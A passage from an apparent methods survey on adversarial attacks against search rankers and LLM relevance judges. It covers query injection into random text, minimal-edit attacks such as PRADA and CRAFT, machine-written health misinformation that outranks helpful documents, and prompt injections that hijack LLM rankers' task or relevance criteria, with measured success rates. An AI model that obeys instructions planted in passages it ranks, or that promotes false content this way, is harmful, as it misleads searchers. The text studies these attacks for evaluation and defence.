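Published attacks have the same ambiguity. The EMPRA study by Bigdeli and colleagues shows several altered versions of a passage that originally ranked 91st for a query asking whether anyone can take prenatal vitamins. The original passage tells readers to inform their doctor about supplements and notes that pregnant women need more of certain nutrients. Copying the query to the front moved the passage to first place. So did adding EMPRA's sentence, which states that anyone can take a prenatal vitamin during pregnancy. An assessor could reasonably raise the grade because that sentence reads like an answer. IDEM added a sentence saying that children can't take these vitamins, which moved the passage to second place. That sentence also answers the query in a way, whether or not it is true.

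To get around this problem, researchers have tried starting with text so irrelevant that the edit can't make it relevant, restricting the edit, or promoting text that is harmful regardless of how well it fits the topic.

### Starting from irrelevant text

Tamber and Lin (2025), in *Illusions of Relevance*, drew passages at random from the 8.4 million in MS MARCO that have at least one complete sentence. Even for the 2019 query with the most known relevant passages, the chance of drawing one of them is about 1 in 38,000. The paper also used scrambled passages that nobody could mistake for an answer, made by drawing single words at random from the collection, usually as many as the random passage had.

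They added either the whole query (query injection) or only its content words (keyword injection) to each passage, at the start, middle or end, and up to three times. They drew five random and five scrambled passages per query to reduce the influence of any single draw. With 97 judged queries from the two TREC years, this gives 485 attacked passages for each setting.

For rerankers, they recorded the attacked passage's rank among the top 100 passages from BM25, and reported how often it finished in the top $k$:

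$$\text{R@}k=\frac{1}{|T|}\sum_{T}\mathbf{1}[\,r'\le k\,]$$

As before, $r'$ is the rank in the attacked run. The formula ignores the clean rank, which is reasonable here because random text doesn't belong near the top. Ranking it first is clearly a mistake whenever BM25 has retrieved a relevant passage. Ranking it in the top five is slightly less clearly a mistake, since a query with only three relevant passages will have irrelevant ones in at least two of those places.

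Tamber and Lin also tested language models as relevance judges. The models grade each passage from 0 to 3 using the TREC definitions. S@3 is the share of attacked passages that receive a 3, and S@2+ is the share that receive a 2 or a 3.

The table shows results for text inserted once at the start of the passage. All figures are percentages, given as R@1 / R@5 for the rerankers and S@3 / S@2+ for the judges.

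| Model | Query in random passage | Query in scrambled passage | Keywords in random passage | Random sentence in relevant passage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MiniLM (reranker) | 13.0 / 36.9 | 8.9 / 35.9 | 6.0 / 28.0 | 0.4 / 62.5 |
| monoT5 base (reranker) | 7.6 / 26.6 | 10.5 / 33.8 | 7.2 / 22.9 | 0.4 / 57.3 |
| monoT5 large (reranker) | 4.5 / 25.6 | 16.7 / 44.5 | 2.3 / 16.3 | 0.0 / 42.1 |
| RankT5 base (reranker) | 1.9 / 8.5 | 4.5 / 21.9 | 0.6 / 6.8 | 7.2 / 74.4 |
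| GPT-4o (judge) | 0.0 / 0.0 | 0.0 / 0.0 | 0.2 / 0.2 | 53.2 / 97.9 |
| Llama-3.1 8B (judge) | 0.6 / 1.4 | 0.0 / 0.8 | 0.8 / 2.1 | 22.6 / 59.5 |

The query columns are strong evidence against the rerankers, which do worse when the query is repeated. With three copies of the query at the start of a scrambled passage, monoT5 large ranked the passage first in 39.0 percent of cases and in the top five in 72.8 percent. No assessor would say that a scrambled passage deserved those ranks because the query had been added to it.

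Labels this certain come from an unrealistically weak attack, since an attacker would rather start from a passage that already ranks near the top. When Tamber and Lin added the query once to the start of passages that monoT5 large had ranked fifth, 71.1 percent moved to first place, compared with 4.5 percent of random passages. But a passage in fifth place may be nearly as good as the one in first, so it is much less clear that these rises were mistakes.

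Query injection is also harder to interpret when the query is a statement. On CLIMATE-FEVER, whose queries are claims about climate change, random passages with the query added came first in 98.9 percent of cases with monoT5 large. Tamber and Lin suggest that the form of the query may explain this. A passage with a claim copied into it at least contains that claim, but copying in a question doesn't answer it. Query form can't be the whole explanation, though, because the rate was still 74.6 percent on FiQA, whose queries are financial questions.

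### Adding clutter to a good answer

The last column of the table describes a different kind of test, sentence injection. Tamber and Lin took the passage that the model scored highest for each query and added a random sentence from elsewhere in MS MARCO, repeating this with five sentences per query. Because the passage starts at the top, the test measures how often the model fails to demote it.

The altered passage still contains whatever made it a good answer. If the other candidates are weak, it may well deserve a place in the top five, so MiniLM's R@5 of 62.5 percent is poor evidence of a fault.

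R@1 is more informative here. The attacker in this study adds a passage to the collection rather than replacing one, so the clean original presumably stays in the list, and the altered copy has to outrank it to come first. The copy should never do so, because it contains the same answer plus an irrelevant sentence. It rarely did when the sentence was at the start, but with the sentence at the end, it ranked first in 16.7 percent of cases on monoT5 base and 14.2 percent on RankT5. This comparison avoids the label problem because nobody has to grade the altered passage to know that it shouldn't outrank its original.

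Tamber and Lin also had GPT-4o write a relevant passage for each query. With a random sentence added at the start, these passages ranked first in 24 to 56 percent of cases, depending on the reranker and the passage length. Tamber and Lin attribute the higher rates mainly to the coherence of generated text. Another likely reason is that the passage no longer had to compete with a copy that lacked the added sentence. These figures are weaker evidence of error than the ones for copied passages, because a well-written answer with one stray sentence could deserve to rank above ordinary web text.

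### Can a language model regrade the altered passages?

One solution is to grade every passage again after the attack. A language model could replace expensive human assessors, but the results for the two judges show why this is risky.

Query injection into random text almost never misled GPT-4o. Yet it gave a perfect score of 3 to 53.2 percent of the relevant passages that opened with an unrelated sentence, and a score of at least 2 to 97.9 percent. A 2 is easier to defend than a 3 here, because grade 2 allows for an answer buried in other material, while grade 3 is for passages dedicated to the query. Adding a second random sentence should have made perfect scores rarer, but their share rose slightly, to 55.7 percent.

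The near-zero failure rate on random text doesn't hold for better passages either. When Tamber and Lin added the query to passages that GPT-4o had graded 2, GPT-4o raised 46.0 percent of them to 3, although the query contains no new information. Most attack studies take their targets from a search system's results, so many of those targets resemble these passages more than they resemble random text.

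If an attack fools the regrading model in the same way as the ranker, the regrading model will give the promoted passage a higher grade, and the researcher will wrongly conclude that the passage deserved its new rank.

Stricter instructions help somewhat. Tamber and Lin told GPT-4o not to give a 3 to a passage with completely unrelated content and to give a 0 for harmful content that has nothing to do with the query. Across all positions and numbers of random sentences, the share of perfect scores fell from about 42 percent to 10 percent on the 2019 queries and 11 percent on the 2020 queries. About 90 percent of passages still received at least a 2, which the definitions arguably allow. But the judge also agreed less with human assessors on ordinary passages, with its average error rising from 0.56 to 0.64 grade points for 2019 and from 0.46 to 0.56 for 2020. A researcher who regrades with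 a language model would therefore need people to grade a sample of the altered passages too, since good agreement on clean text doesn't establish that the judge grades attacked passages reliably.

### Limiting the edit

Most attack studies avoid regrading and try to keep the edit small enough that the old grade still applies. For PRADA, Wu and colleagues require the altered passage $d'$ to stay close to the original $d$:

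$$\text{Sim}(d,d')\ge\epsilon$$

A language model turns each text into a vector, $\text{Sim}$ is the cosine similarity of the two vectors, and $\epsilon$ is the lowest similarity allowed. Wu and colleagues also report the share of words changed.

Both measures compare the new text with the old text and ignore the query. Relevance depends on the query, so even a tiny edit can change the grade. Adding the sentence about curing tables for 28 days to a long furniture page would leave the page very similar to its earlier version, even though it would go from not answering the query to answering it correctly.

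The limits also allow substantial changes. PRADA may replace up to 20 words, which is about a third of an average MS MARCO passage. Even a single-word swap can change the meaning, as when PRADA replaced "minerals" with "metallurgical" in the prenatal vitamins example.

Similarity scores don't separate careful edits from careless ones very well. In the CRAFT study, Bigdeli and colleagues report a similarity of 0.9 for their own attack on the Easy-5 passages from MS MARCO. Brittle-BERT, which puts strings of word fragments in front of the passage, also scored 0.9. They also measure the share of the original wording that survives, which is 1.0 for any attack that only inserts text, whatever that text says.

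Fluency is a separate requirement. Researchers often measure it by perplexity, which is lower when a language model predicts the text better, so lower values mean more fluent writing. EMPRA's altered Easy-5 passages had a perplexity of 34.4, slightly better than the originals' 37.3. This measure helps check whether a filter could catch the attack. But requiring fluency may even make the old relevance grade less reliable, because a fluent sentence about the query is more likely to answer it than a string of fragments.

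Human readers could determine whether the promoted passage deserved its new rank, but only if researchers ask them about relevance. In the EMPRA study, two annotators read each attack's versions of 32 target passages. They judged whether each text looked manipulated and rated its fluency from 1 to 5, but researchers did not ask them whether the passage answered the query.

Their answers to the manipulation question are also hard to use. A score of 1 means that no passage looked manipulated, yet the unaltered originals scored only 0.50. EMPRA's passages scored 0.59 and those rewritten by GPT-4 scored 0.64. Bigdeli and colleagues take such scores as a sign that the attacks preserve readers' confidence. But with two annotators and 32 passages, the gap between EMPRA and the originals amounts to about six judgments. Agreement between the annotators, measured by kappa (0 is chance level and 1 is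 perfect agreement), ranged from 0.01 to 0.50 on manipulation and was only 0.01 on the fluency of EMPRA's passages. The annotators may have been unable to tell which passages had been altered.

### A rule against answering the query

When building CRAFT's training data, its developers required that an added sentence neither answer the query nor contain it. They wanted to avoid easy detection, but the rule, if followed, would also help preserve the passages' original relevance grades.

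In one example, CRAFT added a sentence to a passage for a query about learning to fill out an income tax return. The sentence said that the process involves carefully reviewing each section for accuracy, and the passage rose from rank 72 to rank 4. The sentence sounds helpful but doesn't explain how to fill out a return, so the rise looks like a mistake by the ranker.

Other examples are less convincing. For the query "what is oxycodone", CRAFT added a sentence to someone's story about withdrawal symptoms. The sentence describes oxycodone as a prescribed opioid often combined with acetaminophen, which most people would call an answer. The passage didn't rise far enough, so Bigdeli and colleagues count it as a failed attack, although a better ranker might have promoted it. For "what is a straddle", the added sentence defines the term as used in options trading, which answers one reading of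 the question.

Some grades would change even with perfect compliance. CRAFT also required each added sentence to include at least five key terms, or close equivalents, from the query and its top-ranked passages. An irrelevant passage can move from grade 0 to grade 1 when it gains on-topic text, even if that text doesn't answer the query. It would then deserve to rank above passages still at grade 0, so a rise from rank 998 to rank 700 could be entirely correct. A rise into the top ten is much harder to justify this way, at least for queries with many good answers.

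### Promoting text that is harmful whatever its relevance

The label problem matters less if the promoted text is bad for the reader however closely it matches the query. Tamber and Lin ran a small test in which they added toxic sentences to relevant passages. The sentences were machine-generated, and people or classifiers had labelled them as toxic. GPT-4o still gave a perfect score to 41.4 percent of these passages, compared with 63.1 percent of passages with random sentences of similar length. The rerankers often ranked passages with toxic sentences as high as those with random ones, or higher. RankT5 kept 90.3 percent of passages in the top five after a toxic sentence was added, compared with 81.0 percent after a random one.

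Bigdeli, Bagheri and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial Attacks against Neural Ranking Models via In-Context Learning*, built an evaluation on this idea using the 2020 and 2021 TREC Health Misinformation collections. Each topic asks whether a treatment works, for example whether vitamin D cures COVID-19. Assessors judged documents for relevance, correctness and credibility. *Helpful* documents are relevant, correct and credible, while *harmful* ones are relevant and credible-looking but wrong.

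The researchers kept topics with at least one helpful and one harmful document, which left 22 of the 46 topics from 2020 and 27 of the 35 from 2021. They took up to ten documents of each kind per topic. A language model was then given up to three of the harmful documents, either from the same topic or from other topics, and wrote new harmful ones. Four rankers scored the new documents and the helpful ones.

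The main measure is the *Mean Help-Defeat Rate*. For a query $q$ with $n$ helpful documents $d_i^+$, each attack document $\tilde d_j$ gets a score for the share of helpful documents it outranks:

$$\text{HDR}(q,\tilde d_j)=\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\mathbf{1}\left[s(q,\tilde d_j)>s(q,d_i^+)\right]$$

Here $s$ is the ranker's score. The mean over all $m$ attack documents for the query is

$$\text{MHDR}(q)=\frac{1}{m}\sum_{j=1}^{m}\text{HDR}(q,\tilde d_j)$$

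Suppose a query has four helpful documents and two attack documents. If one attack document outranks three of the helpful ones and the other outranks one, their rates are 0.75 and 0.25, and the mean is 0.50. A ranker whose scores did not depend on truth would also give about 0.50 if the harmful and helpful documents were otherwise alike.

Documents that GPT-4o wrote from examples on other topics reached 96.4 percent on the 2020 topics with one of OpenAI's embedding models and 97.2 percent on the 2021 topics with monoT5. The examples may not have been necessary, since a simpler method that gave the model only the topic and the false position to defend reached 99.2 percent in one 2020 test. Reversing the facts in helpful documents gave 59 to 72 percent, and rewriting or paraphrasing existing harmful documents often gave less than 50 percent.

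The rises are clearly bad for readers, but it is debatable whether they are ranking errors. Developers train many rankers on MS MARCO's labels, which don't record whether a passage is true. A document that confidently gives the wrong answer about vitamin D is still on topic, so a ranker trained on these labels may be doing what it was trained to do when it promotes that document. The test therefore measures danger to the reader more than how badly the ranker misjudges relevance.

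The experiment also does not show how much of the effect comes from the false content. The attack documents are answers written by a language model, while the helpful ones are existing news articles and web pages. The experiment did not test correct documents from the same model. If those also beat nine in ten of the helpful ones, the effect would come from the kind of writing rather than the false content.

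Some of the documents labeled harmful may not have been harmful. Bigdeli and colleagues asked GPT-4o whether each document took the intended false position. Among documents GPT-4o had itself written from examples on other topics, it found that position in 85.2 percent for 2021 and 67.9 percent for 2020. Among those from a smaller DeepSeek model, it found the position in only 31.1 percent for 2020, although these documents had defeat rates above 94 percent with all four rankers.

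The published figures limit how far this can distort the result. Assuming a defeat rate of 94.9 percent, equal weight for each document and no errors in GPT-4o's check, the most favourable case for the rankers is that the 68.9 percent of documents without the false position beat every helpful document. That would account for 68.9 points of the defeat rate. The other 26.0 points would have to come from the 31.1 percent of documents that were really harmful, so those documents beat at least about 84 percent of their helpful competitors (26.0/31.1). On this evidence, the rankers did promote false documents, but fewer than a third of the documents in the test were false in the intended way.

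## How are pairs, sets and short lists built for rankers that compare passages?

Pairwise, listwise and setwise rankers compare two or more passages at a time, so a researcher who tests one must also choose the target passage's competitors. The target might beat one competitor but lose to another. Testing it against every possible combination would take far too many model calls, so researchers sample small comparisons of two or four passages.

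In *The Ranking Blind Spot*, Qian, Zeng and colleagues (2025) built such comparisons from the relevance grades for the TREC 2019 and 2020 queries. They studied instruction injection, which largely avoids the problem of outdated grades. An instruction to the ranker adds nothing about how long concrete takes to cure, so page D still deserves a 0 after the attack and nobody has to grade it again.

The tests covered both variants of the attack. *Decision Objective Hijacking* replaces the ranker's task with one whose answer is the target passage. *Decision Criteria Hijacking* redefines relevance to favour the target passage.

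### From grades to test cases

For pairs, Qian and colleagues join each grade-3 passage with passages of lower grades. In the example, this pairs A with B, C, and D. The other three possible pairs are left out because they don't contain a perfect answer. They insert the attack into the lower-graded passage, and it succeeds if the ranker switches its choice to that passage.

Some of these three pairs are more serious tests than others. An attack counts as one success whether it makes the ranker prefer D to A, which gives the reader a page about garden tables, or B to A, which still gives the reader the answer but makes it take longer to find.

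For lists, Qian and colleagues take four passages of descending grade. TREC has four grades, so a list can hold one passage of each. They insert the attack into the lowest-graded passage. In their appendix, they define success as a better position, "especially reaching the top", but their results count only first place.

For sets, the attack succeeds if the ranker selects the attacked passage as the most relevant. It is less clear how the researchers built the sets, because the two published accounts conflict.

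A single query can supply more cases than is practical to run. For example, a query with 10 passages of grade 3, 20 of grade 2, 30 of grade 1 and 100 of grade 0 gives 10 × 150 = 1,500 pairs of a grade 3 passage and a lower-graded one, and 10 × 20 × 30 × 100 = 600,000 lists with one passage of each grade. Qian and colleagues therefore report at most 4,096 cases for each combination of model, paradigm, injection type and query set.

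However, a query without any grade-3 passage gives no pairs of this kind and no list with all four grades. An attacker may have the best chance on such queries, since the competing answers are weaker.

### What the 2026 study adds

Yin and colleagues repeated these experiments using the code that Qian and colleagues had released, and they describe the procedure in more detail:

1. They draw pairs from two fixed relevance grades and include each pair in both orders.
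2. For sets and lists, they draw four passages across the grades and shuffle them.
3. They run the ranker on the clean passages and record its choice or ranking.
4. They draw the target at random from the passages that the ranker did not choose as most relevant.
5. They add the injection to the target, run the ranker again on the same passages, and compute the success rate over the valid outputs.

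The order of the passages matters because language models often favour one position regardless of the text. The pairwise prompt contains the query, then the two passages, then a request for the answer. An injection at the end of the second passage comes right before that request, while the whole second passage separates an injection in the first from it. If the researcher tests only one order, the effect of the injection can't be separated from the effect of its position.

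Shuffling also keeps input order from matching relevance in sets and lists. The phrase "descending relevance" in the 2025 appendix could describe only which grades a list contains, or also the order in which the ranker sees the passages. If the passages appeared from best to worst, a ranker that copied the input order would produce a perfect clean run, and the target would always be last in the input.

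Yin and colleagues describe the limit of 4,096 cases as per query in one place and per experiment in another. It must be per experiment, because a per-query limit would allow up to 176,128 cases for the 43 queries from 2019, and no count in either study's results exceeds 4,096. ielab's *Ranking Attack Reproduce*, the code release for the 2026 study, also describes 4,096 as the number of samples per experiment. Spread over the 2019 queries, 4,096 cases average about 95 per query.

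A set of four also resembles one step of a real setwise ranking. In the heapsort that ielab uses to rerank whole lists, the model compares one passage with three others at a time. However, the sampled sets have a much wider spread of grades than most of those steps would, because most candidates in a real list are irrelevant or ungraded.

The construction is harder to apply to data with fewer grades. SciFact, a fact-checking collection, has only two, so a set of four passages has to repeat a grade. If a set contains two relevant passages and the attack changes the ranker's choice from one to the other, the attack counts as a success even though the new choice is labeled as equally relevant.

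Yin and colleagues found lower success rates on SciFact than on Touché-2020, a collection of arguments with a finer grading scale. This surprised them because SciFact's documents are shorter (214 words on average, compared with 292), and attacks otherwise tended to work better on shorter texts. They suggest that SciFact's two-grade scale is the cause, which is possible, but the two collections also differ in subject and in what counts as relevant.

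### Choosing the target by grade or by the ranker's output

In the 2025 appendix, the attack on a pair always goes into the lower-graded passage, which is a *grade-based* rule. In the 2026 account, it goes into whichever passage the ranker rejected in the clean run, which is an *output-based* rule. The two rules give the same target unless the ranker preferred the lower-graded passage in the clean run.

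Suppose a ranker orders 1,000 clean pairs and puts the better passage first in 800. The output-based rule targets the passage ranked second, which is the worse passage in those 800 pairs and the better passage in the other 200. If the attack flips 90 percent of each group, it succeeds 900 times. But 180 of those successes correct the ranker's mistakes, so only 720 make the ranking worse.

The ranker chose correctly 800 times before the attack and 260 times after it. Those 260 comprise 80 pairs in which the attack failed to change a correct choice and 180 in which it corrected a mistake. Accuracy therefore fell from 80 to 26 percent, which is severe damage but less than a reader would expect from treating the 90 percent success rate as a measure of harm.

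With the grade-based rule, the result depends on how the researcher treats the 200 clean mistakes. In those pairs, the ranker already prefers the passage before the attack is added to it, so the attack cannot move it ahead. The table's figures are calculated as if the ranker still prefers that passage after the attack.

| Target | What counts as a success | Successes | Cases | Success rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
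| The passage the ranker rejected | The ranker switches to it | 900 | 1,000 | 90% |
| The lower-graded passage | The ranker switches to it | 720 | 1,000 | 72% |
| The lower-graded passage, leaving out pairs with a clean mistake | The ranker switches to it | 720 | 800 | 90% |
| The lower-graded passage | The ranker chooses it, whatever it chose before | 920 | 1,000 | 92% |

The ranker and the attack are the same in every row. The first and third rows also have the same success rate, but only the third row's flips are all harmful.

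Judging by the published counts, Qian and colleagues seem to have used the output-based rule for pairs. In the main text, they write that they target passages "initially deemed less relevant or ranked lower", which could fit either rule. ielab lists separate scripts for pairs, sets and lists in the README but doesn't state the target rule there.

Qwen3-1.7B, a small open model, flipped its choice in 4,089 of 4,096 pairs under task replacement. Under the rule in the second row of the table, the success rate can't be higher than the ranker's clean accuracy, so the model would have needed to choose the better passage in at least 4,089 clean pairs. That is very hard to believe, since Yin and colleagues measured an nDCG@10 of only 0.62 for the same model in a setwise test without any attack.

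The third row doesn't fit because every model has 4,096 cases, whereas under that rule the number would vary with each model's mistakes unless the researchers drew replacements. The fourth row doesn't fit well either. Under redefinition, Qwen3-1.7B chose the attacked passage in only 125 of 4,096 pairs. If that was always the lower-graded passage, the model chose the better one in 97 percent of pairs while under attack. The output-based rule can explain this result without such high accuracy, and Yin and colleagues also describe that rule after working with the original code.

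The output-based rule is defensible because it guarantees that the ranker did not already prefer the target, so every success is a change in its output. For testing whether a ranker follows instructions hidden in a passage, the passage's grade matters little, because following an instruction to choose A shows the same weakness as following one to choose D. Yin and colleagues acknowledge that a flip can replace a worse passage with a better one, so they measure ranking quality separately.

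The output-based rule can also undo the balance that comes from showing each pair in both orders. Suppose a ranker always chooses the first passage, and 500 pairs are each shown in both orders. The ranker makes 500 mistakes in the clean run, and the output-based target is always the second passage. If the ranker keeps choosing the first passage during the attack, the success rate is 0 percent, so a ranker that ignores the text looks perfectly robust. Under the grade-based rule, the target would be first in half the cases and second in the other half.

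For sets of four, the output-based rule changes the typical target even if the ranker is fairly accurate. Suppose that in 1,000 clean sets the ranker chooses the grade-3 passage 800 times, the grade-2 passage 150 times and the grade-1 passage 50 times. Drawing the target at random from the other three passages gives:

| Grade of the target | Number of sets |
|---|---|
| 3 | 67 |
| 2 | 283 |
| 1 | 317 |
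| 0 | 333 |

Only a third of the targets are irrelevant passages. In 350 of the 1,000 sets, the target has grade 2 or 3, which TREC counts as relevant. If the target were always the lowest-graded passage, as the 2025 appendix describes for lists, all 1,000 targets would have grade 0. A study that uses the output-based rule could fix most of this by reporting success rates separately for each combination of the clean choice's grade and the target's grade.

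### One attacked passage or many?

The accounts of setwise tests disagree about how many passages are attacked at once, as well as about the target rule. In the 2025 appendix, Qian and colleagues describe attacking all grade-0 passages among the top 100 at once and counting the cases in which "the attacked passage becomes the preferred selection". Yin and colleagues describe sets of four passages, with one attacked in each set.

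The number of attacked passages strongly affects the success rate. In a set with one relevant passage and three irrelevant ones, a ranker that chooses at random selects an attacked passage 25 percent of the time if only one carries the attack, and 75 percent of the time if all three irrelevant passages do. Sets taken from a real top 100 will often contain four irrelevant passages, and if all four carry the attack, any choice the ranker makes counts as a success for the attack.

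The measured success rate can also overstate how often each attacker wins. If three shops add the same injection and the ranker always selects one of them, each equally often, the researcher records a success rate of 100 percent, but each shop wins only a third of the time.

The published results fit sets of four better than complete lists. Setwise cases and pairs are both capped at 4,096, which would be an odd coincidence if the setwise cases came from sorting 43 complete lists. ielab's code also separates the test of success rates on sets of four from the test that reranks 100 candidates. Qian and colleagues also tested whole rankings by attacking every grade-0 passage in the top 100, and the appendix entry on sets probably describes that test by mistake.

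### The main results

The table gives the 2025 results on the TREC 2019 queries for the smallest model that Qian and colleagues tested and for Llama-3.3-70B, an open model with 70 billion parameters. The numbers in brackets are the counts of successes and valid cases.

| Paradigm | Injection type | Qwen3-1.7B | Llama-3.3-70B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pairwise | Task replacement | 99.83% (4,089/4,096) | 100.00% (4,096/4,096) |
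| Pairwise | Redefinition | 3.05% (125/4,096) | 99.95% (4,094/4,096) |
| Setwise | Task replacement | 92.14% (3,505/3,803) | 97.15% (3,858/3,971) |
| Setwise | Redefinition | 69.36% (2,560/3,690) | 99.90% (3,968/3,972) |
| Listwise | Task replacement | 16.26% (641/3,942) | 78.95% (2,749/3,482) |
| Listwise | Redefinition | 28.64% (992/3,463) | 99.95% (3,827/3,829) |

The results for the 2020 queries are within three percentage points of these in every row. The listwise figures for task replacement are unreliable because Yin and colleagues later found an error in the injected text for that test.

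Llama-3.3-70B is clearly vulnerable. It chose the attacked passage almost every time in five of the six tests, whichever target rule produced these cases. Even if it had chosen the wrong passage in 20 percent of pairs without an attack, it would still have switched to a worse passage in about 80 percent of all pairs.

GPT-4.1-mini, a commercial model from OpenAI, was about as easy to attack. Under redefinition, it chose the attacked passage in all 4,096 pairs from 2019 and put it first in 4,091 of 4,096 lists.

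Qian and colleagues conclude that stronger models are more vulnerable, but this depends on the injection type. The figures below are pairwise success rates for four Qwen3 models on the 2019 queries.

| Model | Task replacement | Redefinition |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B | 99.83% | 3.05% |
| Qwen3-8B | 91.36% | 26.78% |
| Qwen3-14B | 85.25% | 98.17% |
| Qwen3-32B | 99.44% | 95.09% |

Redefinition works far better on the two larger models than on the smallest. Task replacement works slightly better on the smallest model than on the largest, and worst on Qwen3-14B. Yin and colleagues also tested a model with 0.6 billion parameters. Redefinition flipped 75 percent of its pairs, compared with 3 percent for Qwen3-1.7B in the same tests, so smaller models aren't consistently safer against redefinition.

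One possible explanation is that Qwen3-1.7B often chooses the passage in the same position, regardless of what the two passages say. Under the output-based rule, this would look like resistance to the attack. The researchers could check this by reporting how often each model chooses the first passage in the clean run and how often it chooses the higher-graded one, but their tables don't include either rate.

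Clean accuracy also affects comparisons between models. The output-based rule gives each ranker its own targets, and a weak ranker will have more good passages among them because it makes more mistakes. Two models can therefore face different attacks on the same 4,096 pairs. To compare models of different sizes fairly, a researcher could use only the pairs in which both models chose the higher-graded passage in both orders.

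In all these tests, the injection came at the end of the target passage. Qian and colleagues also tried redefinition at the beginning with four models. For three of them, the pairwise rates were close to those at the end, but for Qwen3-32B the rate fell from 95.09 to 58.79 percent (2,408 of 4,096 pairs). That drop is hard to reconcile with their conclusion that the vulnerability doesn't depend on placement. Yin and colleagues found almost the same drop, from 95.36 to 57.91 percent.

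### First place or any improvement?

Of the three formats, only a list shows partial success, where an attack moves a passage up without putting it first. In a pair, a passage that moves up is always first. With a set, the researcher sees only which passage the model selects, so an attack that raises a passage from last choice to second doesn't change the output.

Yin and colleagues count only first place in all three paradigms, so that the definition of success is the same throughout. For lists, this gives

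$$\text{ASR}_{\text{first}}=\frac{1}{|V|}\sum_{V}\mathbf{1}[\,r'=1\,]$$

Here $V$ is the set of cases with valid output, and $r'$ is again the target's rank in the attacked run. If the target never starts in first place, this rate can't exceed the share of targets that rise at all.

Suppose passage D starts last in 1,000 lists of four. After the attack, it comes first in 300 lists, second in 200, third in 250 and last in 250. The success rate is 30 percent if only first place counts and 75 percent if any rise counts. The average gain is 1.55 places.

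These results are close to those of a ranker that puts the four passages in random order, which would place D first 25 percent of the time and raise it from last place 75 percent of the time. Counting any rise as a success would therefore make a ranker look highly vulnerable when its output is only unstable. Requiring first place is the better rule for such short lists, although it discards information about attacks that partly work.

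The rule for choosing the target also affects the success rate expected by chance. In a list of four passages, a random order raises a target that starts second, third or last 25, 50 or 75 percent of the time, respectively. The average is 50 percent if those starting positions are equally likely. The target's chance of coming first is 25 percent wherever it starts. A success rate that counts any rise can therefore change with the choice of target even when the injection has no effect on the ranker.

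The choice of success rule makes little difference for Llama-3.3-70B under redefinition, since the target came first in all but two of 3,829 lists. For Qwen3-1.7B, the target came first in 992 of 3,463 lists, and the published figures don't include its rank in the other 2,471. It may have moved up in many of those lists or in none, so the gap of 71 percentage points between the two models could be much smaller under the looser rule. Reporting the full distribution of final ranks, which takes four numbers per test, would let readers apply either rule.

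Qian and colleagues measured gains in position in a small test with real web pages. They took ten queries, most of them based on trending topics, and collected the top ten Google results for each. Two Llama-3 models ranked the pages by pairwise comparison, using eleven ranking prompts. They added the injection to the end of the page that the model had ranked last, so the target was output-based.

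A page that won all its comparisons would have risen nine places. Depending on the ranking prompt, the average gain was 2.1 to 4.7 places with the 8-billion-parameter model and 0.75 to 2.25 with the 70-billion-parameter model. These gains are modest compared with the nearly perfect pairwise success rates of Llama-3.3-70B, and the larger model was less vulnerable here. List size can't be the only explanation, because the web test also used an earlier Llama version and whole web pages, in which a short injection makes up less of the text.

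The sample is also very small, with ten queries, and two of them may be missing from the larger model's results. Several of that model's average changes in rank, such as 0.88 and 1.38 places, can't be averages of ten whole numbers but could be averages of eight.

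## Does a high success rate on small sets mean a damaged ranking?

Llama-3.3-70B chose the attacked passage in almost every set of four, but a search engine combines many such choices into one ranking, and most users read only the top of it. Whether an attack harms them depends on how the engine combines the choices and how many passages contain the attack.

### From choices to a ranking

Zhuang, Zhuang and colleagues (2023), in *A Setwise Approach for Effective and Highly Efficient Zero-shot Ranking*, build the ranking with heapsort, which keeps the candidates in a tree. With sets of four and 100 candidates, it works like this:

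1. The system puts one passage at the top of the tree and up to three below each passage, until all 100 have a place.
2. Starting near the bottom, it shows the model a passage together with the three below it. If the model picks one of the three, that passage swaps places with the one above. The passage that moved down then faces the ones now below it.
3. Once the system has worked its way up the tree, the passage at the top takes first place in the ranking.
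4. The system removes that passage, moves one from the bottom of the tree to the top, and lets it sink through the same kind of comparison. The passage that replaces it at the top takes second place, and so on until the top ten is complete.

Building this tree takes at least 33 choices, and each further place in the ranking takes at most four more. Zhuang and colleagues mostly used sets of three, which needed 124 to 130 model calls per query, whereas comparing every pair in both orders needs 9,900. A later replication, *Beyond Reproducibility* (2025), found almost the same number of calls.

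Suppose the furniture page D starts at the bottom of the tree and is the only passage that carries an attack. It has to win four sets in a row to take first place. If it wins each with 90 percent probability, and the choices are independent, it comes first 66 percent of the time ($0.9^4$). Real choices won't be independent, because D's text is the same each time. D can also still move up after a loss, since it gets more chances as the passages above it leave the tree.

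Many of the choices have no effect on the top ten. If D beats three other irrelevant passages near the bottom of the ranking and then loses to a good answer, the attack has fooled the model at least once, but readers may see the same results as before.

### What a success costs

A query might have one passage each of grades 3, 2 and 1, and 97 passages with grade 0. In the clean run, the ranker puts the three useful passages first, in the right order, so nDCG@10 is 1. An attack can then lift a grade-0 passage 76 places, from rank 80 to rank 4, and nDCG@10 is still 1.

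Now suppose the attack lifts $m$ of the grade-0 passages above all three useful ones. With linear gain, the score becomes

$$\text{nDCG@10}=\frac{1}{4.76}\left(\frac{3}{\log_2(m+2)}+\frac{2}{\log_2(m+3)}+\frac{1}{\log_2(m+4)}\right)$$

where a term drops out once its passage falls below rank ten.

| Attacked passages at the top | DCG@10 | nDCG@10 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4.76 | 1.00 |
| 1 | 3.32 | 0.70 |
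| 2 | 2.75 | 0.58 |
| 3 | 2.42 | 0.51 |
| 5 | 2.05 | 0.43 |
| 9 | 0.87 | 0.18 |
| 10 | 0.00 | 0.00 |

If only the top passages carried the attack, the success rate is 100 percent in every row but the first. That rate alone doesn't distinguish a ranking that lost 0.30 from one that lost everything.

The first attacked passage does the most damage because it pushes the best answer out of the position with the most weight. Having many other good answers helps only a little. For a query with ten or more grade-3 passages, one attacked passage lowers a perfect score to 0.78 if it ranks first, but only to 0.94 if it ranks tenth.

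The damage also depends on the clean ranking. If the ranker had already put an irrelevant passage first, an attack that replaces it with another irrelevant passage does not make the ranking worse. An attack on a poor ranker can therefore have a high success rate but cause little loss of quality.

### Attacking every irrelevant passage

Yin and colleagues measured the loss directly. BM25 retrieved candidates for the TREC 2019 queries, and each of 15 language models reranked the top 100 with setwise heapsort, in sets of four. They then added an injection to every grade-0 passage among the candidates and repeated the reranking. They tested task replacement and redefinition, each at the start and at the end of the passage, for four attacked runs per model.

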